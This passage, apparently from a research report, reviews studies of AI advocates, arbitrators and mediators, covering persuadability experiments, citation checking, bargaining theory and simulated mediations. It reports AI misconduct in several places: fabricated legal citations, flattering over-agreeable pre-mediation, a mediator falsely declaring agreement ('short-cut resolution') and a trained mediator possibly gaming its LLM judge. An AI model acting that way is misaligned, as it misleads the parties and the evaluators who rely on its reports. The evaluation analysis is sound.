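Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25.

All 20 judge set-ups were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 71 percent of the time. When the gap in skill was widest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won about 67 percent of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 72 percent with GPT-5.1, 73 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90 percent with DeepSeek-chat. With GPT-5.1 as judge, a client with an evenly balanced case would therefore win 72 percent of the time if she had the better AI and 28 percent if the contractor had it.

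GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest figure, 63 percent. Its decisions also changed more than half the time when the briefs swapped places. The better advocate probably had less influence on it because it couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one. An evaluator should check for this before treating low persuadability as a virtue.

It is harder to establish whether the better advocates were persuading or manipulating. If they won by thinking of better points, giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case should narrow the gap. The summary narrowed it in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. So the content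 of the arguments mattered, but it may not explain most of the better advocates' advantage.

They then asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. Like the AI judges, both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. But neither ranked GPT-4o's last, although the AI judges consistently found them the least persuasive. The AI judges may therefore have been responding to something that lawyers do not value. The graduates' judgments are not a firm standard, however, because the two agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

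### Which defences help

Citation checking is the most obvious defence, and arbitrators will need it even when nobody is trying to cheat, because a client who relies on AI to draft documents can mislead the arbitrator without meaning to. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 got 1.2 percent of its case citations wrong in the most obvious ways, such as inventing the case, compared with 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

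Liu and colleagues also planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some false LLM-written case summaries, and had AI agents look for the errors. GPT-5 found 84 percent of them, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63 percent, and 76 percent of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false. In an ordinary file with fewer false citations, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

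Most of the agents caught over 80 percent of the nonexistent cases. GPT-5 found 83 percent of misstated holdings but only 53 percent of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Those databases also lack some cases. Among 132 correct citations that a lookup in one free database missed, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent as false and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. An arbitrator who relies on a poor citation checker could penalise a party for citing a genuine but obscure case.

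A real citation can mislead too. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether the source supports the claim, since a dissent or a blog post carries less weight than a statute. An arbitrator would therefore need to read the cited passage as well as confirm that it exists.

The other side's right to reply can expose both false citations and missing evidence, because the contractor may have the email that the client left out. This right helps people without lawyers less, because they seldom have access to paid legal databases. Hearing both sides at least protects against one-sided argument. Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide without arguments, then showed it only an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. Qwen3-32B with reasoning changed its decision in 93 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11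 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. In their two-sided trials, neither advocate had read the other's argument, so the trials did not test a true reply.

A forum that lets parties comment on a draft award should take both sides' comments together, so that neither side can argue with the arbitrator privately. When the prompt also contained Claude Sonnet 4.5's own earlier decision, the same kind of argument changed that decision in 55 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent without it. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 17 percent to 11. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that challenging AI judges after a verdict with appeals to authority cut their agreement with human preferences from 67 to 48 percent. Agreement fell only from 63.7 to 60.5 percent in a check that balanced which answers were challenged, so the larger drop partly reflects the design of the first test.

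Limits on length are easy to enforce but address a smaller problem. Longer answers changed few verdicts in the table above. In another of Subramanian's tests, however, Haiku and GPT-5.6 without reasoning were 19 and 11 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. Making more arguments does not always help. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the side that made more arguments won 59 percent of the time when Qwen3-8B with reasoning was judging, but only 43 to 45 percent when Gemini 3 Pro was. A strict limit could also hurt a client who doesn't know which facts to leave out.

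Human review catches some of these problems better than others. A reviewer can open the cited case, ask for the missing email and notice that the award repeats one side's wording. But if two law graduates disagree on nearly half of all pairs of arguments, a reviewer is unlikely to notice that the better-written brief won because of its writing. A forum could reduce that advantage by offering both parties the same drafting tool. It could also have an AI restate both briefs in the same plain style, though the restatement might leave out something important.

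### A party that misleads a mediator

A mediator cannot impose a result, so a party gains less by misstating the law and more by misstating what it would accept. Suppose the contractor would settle for $1,200 and the client would pay up to $1,800. Any figure in between leaves both better off than if they kept fighting. But the contractor has a reason to tell the mediator he needs more than $1,200, and the client has a reason to say she can't pay as much as $1,800. If both exaggerate too much, the mediation ends without a deal even though one was possible.

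The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1983 result in economics, shows that no mediator can fully solve this problem. The theorem is about a seller and a buyer, and it applies to a settlement because the contractor is in effect selling his claim. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) sets out the assumptions. Each side privately knows its own limit, and the two limits are independent. Neither side takes part if it expects to lose, nobody outside adds money, and each side does what is best for itself given the other's strategy. Under these assumptions, no procedure can in general guarantee every deal that would benefit both sides.

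In the standard example, the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let g be the gap, the buyer's maximum minus the seller's minimum. Positive gaps of size g have probability density 1 − g, so if every worthwhile deal went through, the expected gain would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. According to *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024), the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the gap is at least 1/4. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 instead gives 9/64, about 84 percent of the full gain.

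If the limits in the invoice dispute range from $0 to $3,000, the client's maximum must exceed the contractor's minimum by at least $750 for them to settle. In one procedure that achieves the highest possible average combined gain, both sides submit sealed offers and split the difference if the client's offer is at least as high as the contractor's demand. If both play their best strategies, a client with a maximum of $1,800 offers $1,450 and a contractor with a minimum of $1,200 demands $1,550, so they miss a deal worth $600. If the client's maximum were $2,100, she would offer $1,650 and they would settle at $1,600.

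The table compares four mediators on these assumptions.

| Mediator | When the parties agree | Expected gain | With a $3,000 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both limits | Whenever a deal would help both | 1/6 | $500 |
| Best possible when limits are private | Gap of at least 1/4 | 9/64 | $422 |
| Always proposes the midpoint | Both prefer the midpoint to no deal | 1/8 | $375 |
| Maximises its own profit from the deal | Gap of at least 1/2 | 1/12 | $250 |

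Even the best procedure misses 44 percent of the deals that would help both sides, but these are the deals with the least to gain. The midpoint mediator does slightly worse, but the parties have no reason to lie to it because nothing they say changes its proposal. The last mediator keeps the difference between what one side pays and the other receives. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2024) also studies this arrangement. In this example the mediator keeps half of the $250, which is a good reason not to pay an AI mediator's vendor this way.

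A more capable AI faces the same limit, because the limit comes from the parties' incentives. But real disputes may not meet the assumptions behind it. Some people honestly report the most they would pay or the least they would accept, and a mediator may be able to check a claim that a party cannot pay. If both sides know that the contractor would accept $1,000 and the client would pay it, the mediator can propose $1,000. A mediator can also widen the range of deals both sides would accept by finding something that is easy for one side to give and valuable to the other, such as a day's repair work.

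An evaluator who gives test parties private limits should therefore compare an AI mediator with the best possible procedure rather than expect it to secure every deal. To test for manipulation, the evaluator can replay a mediation with the contractor overstating his minimum by $300, then record how far the settlement moves and how often the talks fail. If exaggerating reliably leaves a party better off, parties who use the mediator repeatedly will learn how much to exaggerate.

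## AI mediators in a dispute over an online purchase

An early test of LLMs as mediators covered only what a model would say next. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes over matters such as noisy dogs, an undelivered order and a laptop warranty. Each had four messages, two from each side. A human annotator and GPT-4o then separately chose one to three kinds of intervention for each dispute from a list of 13 published by Canada's Department of Justice, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break.

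Evaluators compared the model's and the humans' choices without knowing which were the model's. They preferred the model's in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and rated the two about the same in nine. The reported result, that the model's choice was better or equivalent in 62 percent of cases, includes the ties. By the same measure, the human's choice was better or equivalent in 56 percent, so the two were about level.

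GPT-4o had a clearer lead in writing messages. Given the kinds of intervention the human had chosen, it wrote a message that evaluators preferred to the human's in 60 percent of disputes and rated at least as good in 84 percent. The humans misunderstood the dispute more often, and evaluators marked them down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. But none of the annotators or evaluators had experience in mediation or spoke English as a first language, so fluent English may explain some of the model's lead.

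The evaluators also compared the messages for neutrality. This can catch a message that openly takes sides, but it could miss a mediator that sounds even-handed every time and still asks the same kind of party to give way in all 50 disputes. Each dispute stopped at the mediator's message, so the evaluation didn't test how the parties would have replied.

### The jersey dispute

Most research on live AI mediation of disputes over online purchases uses one role-play scenario, a quarrel about a basketball jersey. For *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario with an expert in dispute resolution and had more than 4,000 people from over 75 countries act it out by text chat. The buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and says the wrong one arrived. The seller says the listing never named a player and all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other.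 The two sides read different accounts of what happened, so they argue about the facts as well as the remedy.

The buyer and seller can negotiate over a full or partial refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies. Before they start, each person divides 100 points among these issues to show how much each one matters to them. The more points a settlement earns them, the larger their cash bonus.

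About 18 percent of the disputes between two people ended in impasse, compared with 3.5 percent in a similar exercise where people negotiated a new deal. Talks tended to collapse when the seller answered an angry buyer with more anger. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) found an impasse rate of 33 percent in the quarter of disputes where participants reported the most frustration and 6 percent where they reported the least. A mediator should therefore step in before the seller replies angrily.

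### From old transcripts to live disputes

*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether a GPT model could tell from the recorded disputes when to step in, and *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended this work. After each exchange, GPT-4 scored the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled. These averages include the last few exchanges, when it may have been obvious that the talks were failing. But the scores were also higher when participants reported more frustration, and the model never saw those reports.

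The researchers then showed 106 people one intervention by the model and one by an untrained human in the same dispute. Seventy-one thought the model's would be more effective, and 35 thought the human's would. All of them had read the dispute only up to the point of intervention, so they were predicting each intervention's effect.

The next stage used 98 live disputes between two people, with a third person as a novice mediator. The parties settled 81 percent of the time when the mediator spoke and 77 percent when the mediator stayed silent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o later read each transcript without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have intervened. In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11 percent ended in impasse, compared with 29 percent in the other half.

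That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. In an easy dispute, neither the novice nor the model intervenes, so their timing matches perfectly and the parties settle anyway. In a long and hostile one, the model may call for many interventions, and the match gets worse each time the novice doesn't make one. Matching the model's timing may therefore be a sign of an easy dispute rather than a cause of settlement.

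A second measure compared the novices' reasons for intervening, such as escalation or a misunderstanding, with the model's, and left out disputes in which the novice never spoke. Novices whose reasons matched the model's also had fewer impasses (p = .013). This result is more persuasive, but it doesn't account for how hard each dispute was, and it can't show whether an AI mediator helps because the model didn't mediate.

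### The September 2026 experiment

Hale and Gratch ran the dispute with 164 people, all playing the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers stay calm and Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a novice human mediator and 59 had none.

The AI mediator used two models. GPT-5-mini read each new message and scored the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and if the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote to the parties. The human mediators, recruited online like the sellers, had almost the same instructions. They were told to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but to step in if there were personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings or unreasonable demands. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points. The sellers learned in a debriefing which of the other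 participants had been AI.

A novice mediator could earn a bonus of $1.50 to $3 if the parties settled, but got no bonus if they walked away. The size of the bonus depended on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved.

### Counting what each side gains

Each side's points come from a simple formula:

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

Here w is the number of points the person gave an issue, and ℓ is how well they did on it, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides, and walking away earns both sides nothing.

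The AI buyer always had the same priorities, based on the average human buyer in the earlier disputes. It gave 57 points to a refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to receiving an apology. The human sellers chose their own priorities. On average they gave 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to having the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own review up and 15 to an apology.

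Integrative potential measures how far the two sides' priorities differ, and therefore how much they could gain by trading. If b and s are the lists of points that the buyer and seller gave the four issues, then:

Integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

The numerator is the product of the two sides' points on each issue, summed over all issues. The denominator is the product of the lengths of the two lists of points, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measure is 0 if both sides divide their points identically and 1 if they put their points on entirely different issues.

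Suppose one seller cares mainly about reputation and another mainly about money. In the order refund, buyer's review, seller's review and apology, the buyer's list is (57, 14, 16, 13) and the first seller's is (10, 70, 10, 10). The top of the fraction is 570 + 980 + 160 + 130 = 1,840. The lengths are about 62.2 and 72.1, so the integrative potential is 1 − 1,840 / (62.2 × 72.1), or 0.59. The table compares two possible settlements for each seller.

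| | Seller who values reputation | Seller who values money |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's points (refund, buyer's review, own review, apology) | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 60, 15, 15, 10 |
| Integrative potential | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | Buyer 86, seller 80, total 166 | Buyer 86, seller 25, total 111 |
| No refund, both reviews stay, both apologise | Buyer 27, seller 30, total 57 | Buyer 27, seller 85, total 112 |
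| Impasse | Total 0 | Total 0 |

With the first seller, a good mediator can nearly triple the total by steering the parties to the first settlement, which is better for both. With the second seller, the total is nearly the same either way, and the choice of settlement mostly affects who gets the money. A seller with average priorities would have an integrative potential of only about 0.08, so sellers like the first one were probably uncommon in the experiment.

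The measure also works poorly for apologies. Neither side loses points by apologizing, so both can receive an apology. If both cared only about receiving an apology, the formula would give an integrative potential of zero, even though each could get all 100 points.

### What the mediators changed

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Impasses | 26 (47.3%) | 32 (54.2%) | 29 (58.0%) |
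| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | None | 6.2 |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | None | 7% |

The AI mediator had the lowest impasse rate, but the differences among the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The experiment was too small to rule out that the AI cut the impasse rate by 25 percentage points, or raised it by 11, compared with no mediator. Reliably detecting a true difference of seven points, the size observed, would take about 800 disputes in each group.

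The evidence on emotion is stronger. GPT-4.1 scored every message for anger, fear, sadness and other emotions, with the scores for each message adding up to one. The sellers' negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator intervened and 0.18 just after, but it did not fall significantly after a human mediator's messages. Angry people often calm down a little even if no one steps in, so Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5-mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either, and the change differed significantly among the three groups (p = .01).

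Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the difference among the groups was not significant (p = .11). The AI may therefore have been no better than the novices at raising positive emotion.

Hale and Gratch also report that the AI mediator helped the parties achieve larger joint gains than the novices did when integrative potential was high. This result is marginal (p = .056) and hard to interpret because an impasse counts as zero points. In the example, getting the money-minded seller to accept either settlement adds more than 110 points to the total, and moving the reputation-minded seller from the worse settlement to the better one adds 109. About half the disputes ended in impasse, so the AI could have achieved its result through more settlements, better settlements or both. The analysis also leaves out the unmediated disputes, so it cannot show whether the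 parties would have done as well alone.

The mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off after 38 percent of the parties' messages, and the novices after 7 percent (p < .001). The AI's suggestions were also more concrete. One offered a choice between two complete packages covering the refund, the reviews and who would pay for shipping, while a novice told the parties that they "will have to make some compromises". Better suggestions might explain larger joint gains, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not vary the suggestions separately.

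### An unusually difficult buyer

More than half of the unmediated disputes ended in impasse, three times the rate in the earlier disputes between two people. With a novice mediator present, about 20 percent of the 98 live disputes between people failed, compared with 58 percent when GPT-4o was the buyer. The AI buyer is the most likely explanation for these differences. The participants and payments were not identical across the studies, but walking away cost participants more in the new experiment, because KODIS participants received a small bonus even for an impasse.

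Other models would have produced different disputes. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had LLMs play both sides of the jersey dispute. Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away in 53 percent of disputes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost none. The models also expressed more anger than people did. Having LLMs play both sides has its own problems when researchers use it to test mediators. Calming a human seller who faces an LLM buyer is useful, but when both parties are human, the mediator has to manage two people's anger, and its messages can provoke either of them.

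Novices are also a low standard for judging a mediator. The nearest comparison with professionals concerns pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party for talks. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, guests and noise. Each student talked for about ten minutes, 20 with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose in both groups.

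The AI was too agreeable, however. About 37 percent of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19 percent of the professionals' messages. Students rated the issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, and as less important after talking to a professional. This suggests that the AI made students less flexible, even though it asked each of them to consider the roommates' views. New instructions to challenge vague answers cut the share of affirming messages to 17 percent in a second group of students, but trust no longer rose significantly in that group. A mediator that flatters both sides in private could therefore get good ratings from each while making a settlement harder to reach.

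### Priorities on display and emotions on paper

A real mediator rarely sees a list of what each side wants. In the jersey experiment, both the AI mediator and the novices could read the two sides' lists and look for trades between them. That makes the comparison fair, but GPT-5 may have been better at using the numbers. Bergen and Kraus offer some evidence that an AI could work without such lists. Their system inferred students' preferences from conversation with an error 36 percent lower than the professionals'. Those students had no reason to mislead it, whereas parties in a real dispute may exaggerate what matters to them. Hale and Gratch's experiment would be more realistic if the mediator had to ask the parties what they wanted.

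To check GPT-4.1's emotion scores, Hale and Gratch had people rate 50 of the sellers' messages, with at least four ratings for each. The correlation between the model's scores and the average human rating was 0.58 for anger and 0.44 for compassion, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The measure of negative emotion is the sum of the anger, fear and sadness scores, so two of its three parts are almost unrelated to the human ratings. Fear also contributed as much as anger to the main result, since each had a marginal effect by itself (p = .07).

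Some independent evidence supports this kind of scoring. Rakshit and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the earlier disputes and found that a dispute's average anger score had a correlation of 0.54 with the frustration its participants reported. Fear scores had a correlation of 0.36, so they may pick up some kind of distress even if people would not call it fear. But the scores are based only on text, and a seller who has stopped typing in capital letters may be just as angry as before. Asking the sellers how they felt would help to show whether they were less angry.

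### Neutral by instruction

Hale and Gratch instructed the AI mediator to be neutral but did not measure whether it was. As integrative potential rose, the AI's advantage over the novices grew significantly for sellers (p = .04) but not for buyers (p = .16). This does not show that the AI favoured sellers, because the estimated effects, 0.39 for sellers and 0.27 for buyers, are close enough that the gap could be noise. The buyer was also always an AI, so even a large gap could reflect how the mediator treats text written by another model rather than how it treats buyers.

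An evaluator could measure a mediator's neutrality in three ways, the first of which is to compare each side's gains. Suppose buyers average 30 points without a mediator and 45 with one, while sellers go from 35 to 36. Both sides are better off, and the joint gain would look excellent on its own, but nearly all of it goes to buyers. The mediator could still be neutral if sellers were already getting most of what they could hope for. To find out, the evaluator needs to look at how the mediator produced the gains.

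The second measure is the direction of the concessions the mediator proposes. If our contractor demands $3,000, the client offers $1,000 and the mediator suggests $2,400, the client would cover 70 percent of the gap. The evidence about the tiles may justify one such proposal, but an average of 70 percent over hundreds of varied disputes would be more worrying. Even an average of 50 percent would not prove neutrality, because a mediator who always splits the difference rewards whichever side opens with the more extreme demand.

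When a dispute involves more than money, the evaluator can score each proposal with the points formula. One AI message in Hale and Gratch's paper offers two packages. In the first, the buyer apologises, and the seller removes their own review and gives a 20 percent store credit. If the credit counts as a partial refund and the buyer's review stays up, this package is worth 58.5 points to the buyer and 34.6 to a seller with average priorities. In the second, the buyer returns the jersey for a full refund and pays for shipping, and both sides post neutral updates. If those updates count as removing the reviews, the buyer gets 73 points and the same seller gets 30.3.

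Both packages favour the buyer on this scale. This is weak evidence about the mediator because it comes from one message, the seller in that dispute may have had unusual priorities, and the points don't include the value of getting the jersey back. Scoring every proposal against each seller's own priorities would be much more informative, and Hale and Gratch already have the messages and points needed to do this.

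The third thing to measure is how much pressure the mediator puts on each party. For each side, the evaluator can count how often the mediator asks for a concession, demands proof, calls a position unrealistic or repeats a proposal after a refusal. Human coders should do at least some of the counting, because an LLM coder may share the mediator's bias. Human coding is feasible even in real disputes. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter (2019), in *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, had observers record what mediators and other neutrals did as they handled small claims at the courthouse.

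Unequal pressure is sometimes fair. A mediator instructed to respond to unreasonable demands should put more pressure on the party who makes them. To tell a fair response from bias, the evaluator can have each party do the same thing in turn. If the mediator asks the client to calm down after she calls the contractor a thief, it should respond similarly when he calls her one.

The evaluator can adapt the swap test by stopping a transcript at one point, swapping a feature such as which party is a company or which one writes more fluently, and collecting the mediator's next message many times for each version. This is easier than comparing live conversations, which soon diverge. Comparing the concessions the mediator proposes in each version would reveal a bias that no single conversation could. The evaluator would still need live disputes to check whether small differences in the messages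 add up to different settlements.

### Whose settlement is it?

Mediators have long disagreed about how much to propose. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and find their own solution. An evaluative mediator also suggests terms, gives opinions on the case or predicts what a court would do. Hale and Gratch note that LLM mediators may naturally be more evaluative. The mediator's instructions probably contributed, since they included both sides' priorities and a request to help find agreements that benefit both. Bergen and Kraus told their system not to offer solutions.

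Research on human mediators offers modest support for asking the parties for solutions rather than suggesting or pressing for one. *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?* (Wissler and Weiner, 2017) summarises an American Bar Association review of 47 studies. Suggesting options or recommending a settlement generally either raised settlement rates or made no difference, but had mixed effects on the parties' relationship and their view of the mediation. Pressing the parties sometimes raised and sometimes lowered settlement rates, and tended to harm relationships if it affected them at all. Asking the parties for their own solutions generally raised settlement rates, with no reported negative effects. The review weighted all studies equally regardless of rigour, and many of the studies found no effects.

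Charkoudian and colleagues found much the same in real small claims cases. Asking the parties for solutions had the broadest range of benefits, while solutions offered by the mediator were associated with worse results about four months later. The study controlled for many case features, but mediators may offer more solutions when the parties are already stuck, which would make the offers look worse than they are. The Maryland Judiciary reports that in the state's family courts, participants were more likely to say the other person had listened when mediators both reflected the parties' feelings and asked for their ideas.

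None of this makes a suggestion coercive. The parties in the jersey dispute could refuse every proposal, and nearly half of the AI-mediated disputes ended with someone walking away. A client with no lawyer and no experience of bargaining might never think of offering a good review in exchange for a day's repair work. A mediator who mentions the idea gives her another option, and withholding it would do little to protect her independence.

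A mediator that responds to every second or third message with a finished package leaves the parties little time to work out a solution of their own. They may start to argue about the packages instead of explaining what they need, and a tired client may treat the latest one as a ruling. Hale and colleagues warned in earlier work that parties may rely too heavily on an AI mediator, particularly if it does well at first. Offering two packages can also suggest that only two settlements are possible, when the client might prefer a third or none.

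The *Model Standards* require a voluntary decision but do not specify how many proposals from a mediator are too many, so an evaluator would have to test how proposals affect the parties. One experiment would give the same model two sets of instructions, one allowing proposals from the start and the other allowing only questions until both sides have offered ideas. The evaluator would compare joint gains and each side's share, and record how many of the final terms came from the mediator. The parties could then have a day to withdraw from the settlement without penalty, which would give those who felt pushed into it a chance to say so.

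## Mediation tested with simulated parties

Experiments with human parties need many hundreds of disputes to detect a modest drop in impasses. Real mediations are even harder to study, because they are confidential and slow, and few are similar enough to compare. Researchers have therefore begun using LLMs to play the parties as well as the mediator. *ProMediate* (2025), for example, simulates teaching cases from Harvard that typically take students two or three hours. Simulated parties can also start the same dispute over with each mediator.

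### Disputes from a Chinese court database

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 14,000 simulated mediations of 330 real civil disputes. The disputes come from a public database of China's Supreme People's Court that describes each dispute and its resolution but omits the mediation itself for privacy. In one dispute, a buyer had paid for the right to use a government-managed flat, but the local government halted such transfers before this one was complete.

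GPT-4o extracted the facts, the parties, the points in dispute and the relevant laws from each record, and people checked its work. In the simulation, LLMs play the parties and the mediator. The mediator receives the facts, proposes a solution and lets the parties bargain over it for up to five rounds. The researchers can tell a party to compete, collaborate, compromise, accommodate the other side or avoid conflict, and can give the mediator a search tool for legal provisions.

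They use four measures, the last three on a scale from 0 to 100.

- Success rate is the share of mediations in which every party accepts the final proposal.
- Satisfaction is how the simulated parties rate the outcome.
- Consensus is an LLM's rating of how far the parties came to agree on the main issues.
- Litigation risk is an LLM's rating of how likely the dispute is to end up in court.

| Instructions to the parties | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
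|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55 | 71 | 24 |
| All collaborate | 99% | 61 | 76 | 19 |
| All accommodate | 97% | 53 | 76 | 17 |
| All avoid conflict | 37% | 45 | 61 | 26 |
| One competes | 29% | 43 | 53 | 41 |
| All compete | 11% | 35 | 33 | 64 |

Accommodating parties almost always settled but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no instructions, so a mediator can have a high success rate even when some of the deals are bad. Chen and colleagues note that this and other patterns match theories in social psychology. The match is weak evidence that the simulated parties are realistic, since a model told to put its own interests first will naturally refuse more offers, and its training data probably included the theories.

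The results also depend on the model. When GLM-4-Plus replaced DeepSeek-V3, parties without instructions settled 71 percent of the time. DeepSeek's rate was 82 percent on the full set and 92 percent on a sample of 100 disputes, which appears to be the size of the GLM run as well. Competing parties still did worst under GLM, but the estimate of how many such disputes a mediator could settle differs between the two models.

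One check compared the legal provisions that DeepSeek-V3 cited as mediator with those that human experts had listed for each dispute. The model cited only 30 percent of the listed provisions, and 36 percent with the search tool. A client without a lawyer might not notice the missing provisions.

### Twenty mediations that experts reconstructed

To test the simulation's realism, legal experts wrote out detailed mediations for 20 of the real disputes, and the system simulated the same 20. Three experts then compared each pair on 18 aspects. Of the 360 majority verdicts, 295 were ties, 44 favoured the simulation and 21 favoured the expert-written version. Chen and colleagues conclude that their simulations are indistinguishable from real mediations on most criteria.

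But the experts had no transcripts and compared the simulations with other lawyers' reconstructions, so the result shows only that an LLM can write a mediation about as plausible as a lawyer can. The experts also chose the version they preferred, which may not have been the more lifelike one. On whether the parties refrained from insults, they preferred the simulation in six disputes and the reconstruction in one. Real parties insult each other, so this could well count against the simulation. The reconstructions' clearest lead, on the mediator's attention to fairness, was only five disputes to two.

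### ProMediConv and the proactive mediator

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from 972 cases, mostly about neighbours, work, families and land, in 15 published Chinese books on mediation. The books record some of what the parties said, but in inconsistent formats, so LLMs rebuilt each case as a dialogue that had to follow the recorded facts and agreement. The LLMs were told that a mediation typically ends in agreement, so a model trained on these dialogues will see few examples of a mediator rightly letting the parties leave without one.

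A proactive mediator steers the conversation instead of only responding to requests. In ProMediConv, the mediator chooses one of 11 strategies before writing each message. It might ask one party to see the other's point of view, bring in a mutual friend, or stay deliberately vague about a minor question of blame. With our contractor and client, it might leave open who chose the tiles and move on to the repair.

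LLMs play the parties, and another LLM decides whether the mediation succeeds within 20 turns. Wei and colleagues also classify each party's statements into four states, from denying all responsibility to explicitly accepting a solution. Their mean attribute difference (MAD) is the average number of steps a party moves between its first statement and its last. If the contractor moves from state 1 to state 4 and the client from 2 to 3, the MAD is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

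The table includes ProMediAgent, a mediator the researchers trained on these dialogues and then improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

| Mediator | Success | Average turns | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of strategy | 68% | 12.6 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 12.5 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 10.7 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best prompting method | 86% | 10.5 | 0.90 |
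| ProMediAgent before reinforcement learning | 77% | 11.6 | 0.97 |
| ProMediAgent | 91% | 10.3 | 0.99 |

These models are old or small, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do, but they are more informative about the test. A mediator that picked its strategies at random succeeded 68 percent of the time, which suggests that the simulated parties are easy to please, the LLM judge is lenient, or both. Reinforcement learning raised ProMediAgent's success rate by 14 points, but the parties' positions moved hardly any further than before. ProMediAgent's training reward came from the same kind of LLM score that defines success in the test, so it may have learned to satisfy the judge more than the parties.

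Wei and colleagues found mediators doing this and call it short-cut resolution. In one case, Mr Li's cats bit Mrs Qiu while she was walking her dog. A GPT-3.5 mediator announced that both had agreed to compromise, although Mr Li had just said he would take only partial responsibility. The mediator received full marks for success, but its MAD was 1.5, compared with 3.0 for ProMediAgent in the same dispute. Even ProMediAgent's closing message said only that Mr Li would pay "part of the medical costs", without naming a sum, so the two could soon be arguing about the amount.

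Eight experienced human mediators also judged whether a sample of these mediations had succeeded, and the MAD correlated with their judgments at 0.74. This is encouraging, but the reported p-value of .004 implies only about 13 data points. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the plain success rate matched the mediators' judgments, so it is unclear whether the MAD matches them any better.

### Judging a quarrel and steering it

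*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari et al., 2025) divides an AI mediator's work into judgment and steering. Judgment means identifying unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where a quarrel escalated. Steering means writing a message that calms people and returns them to what they disagree about. The division is useful because a mediator can write a calming message based on a misreading of the quarrel, such as one asking both sides to stop name-calling when only one has done it.

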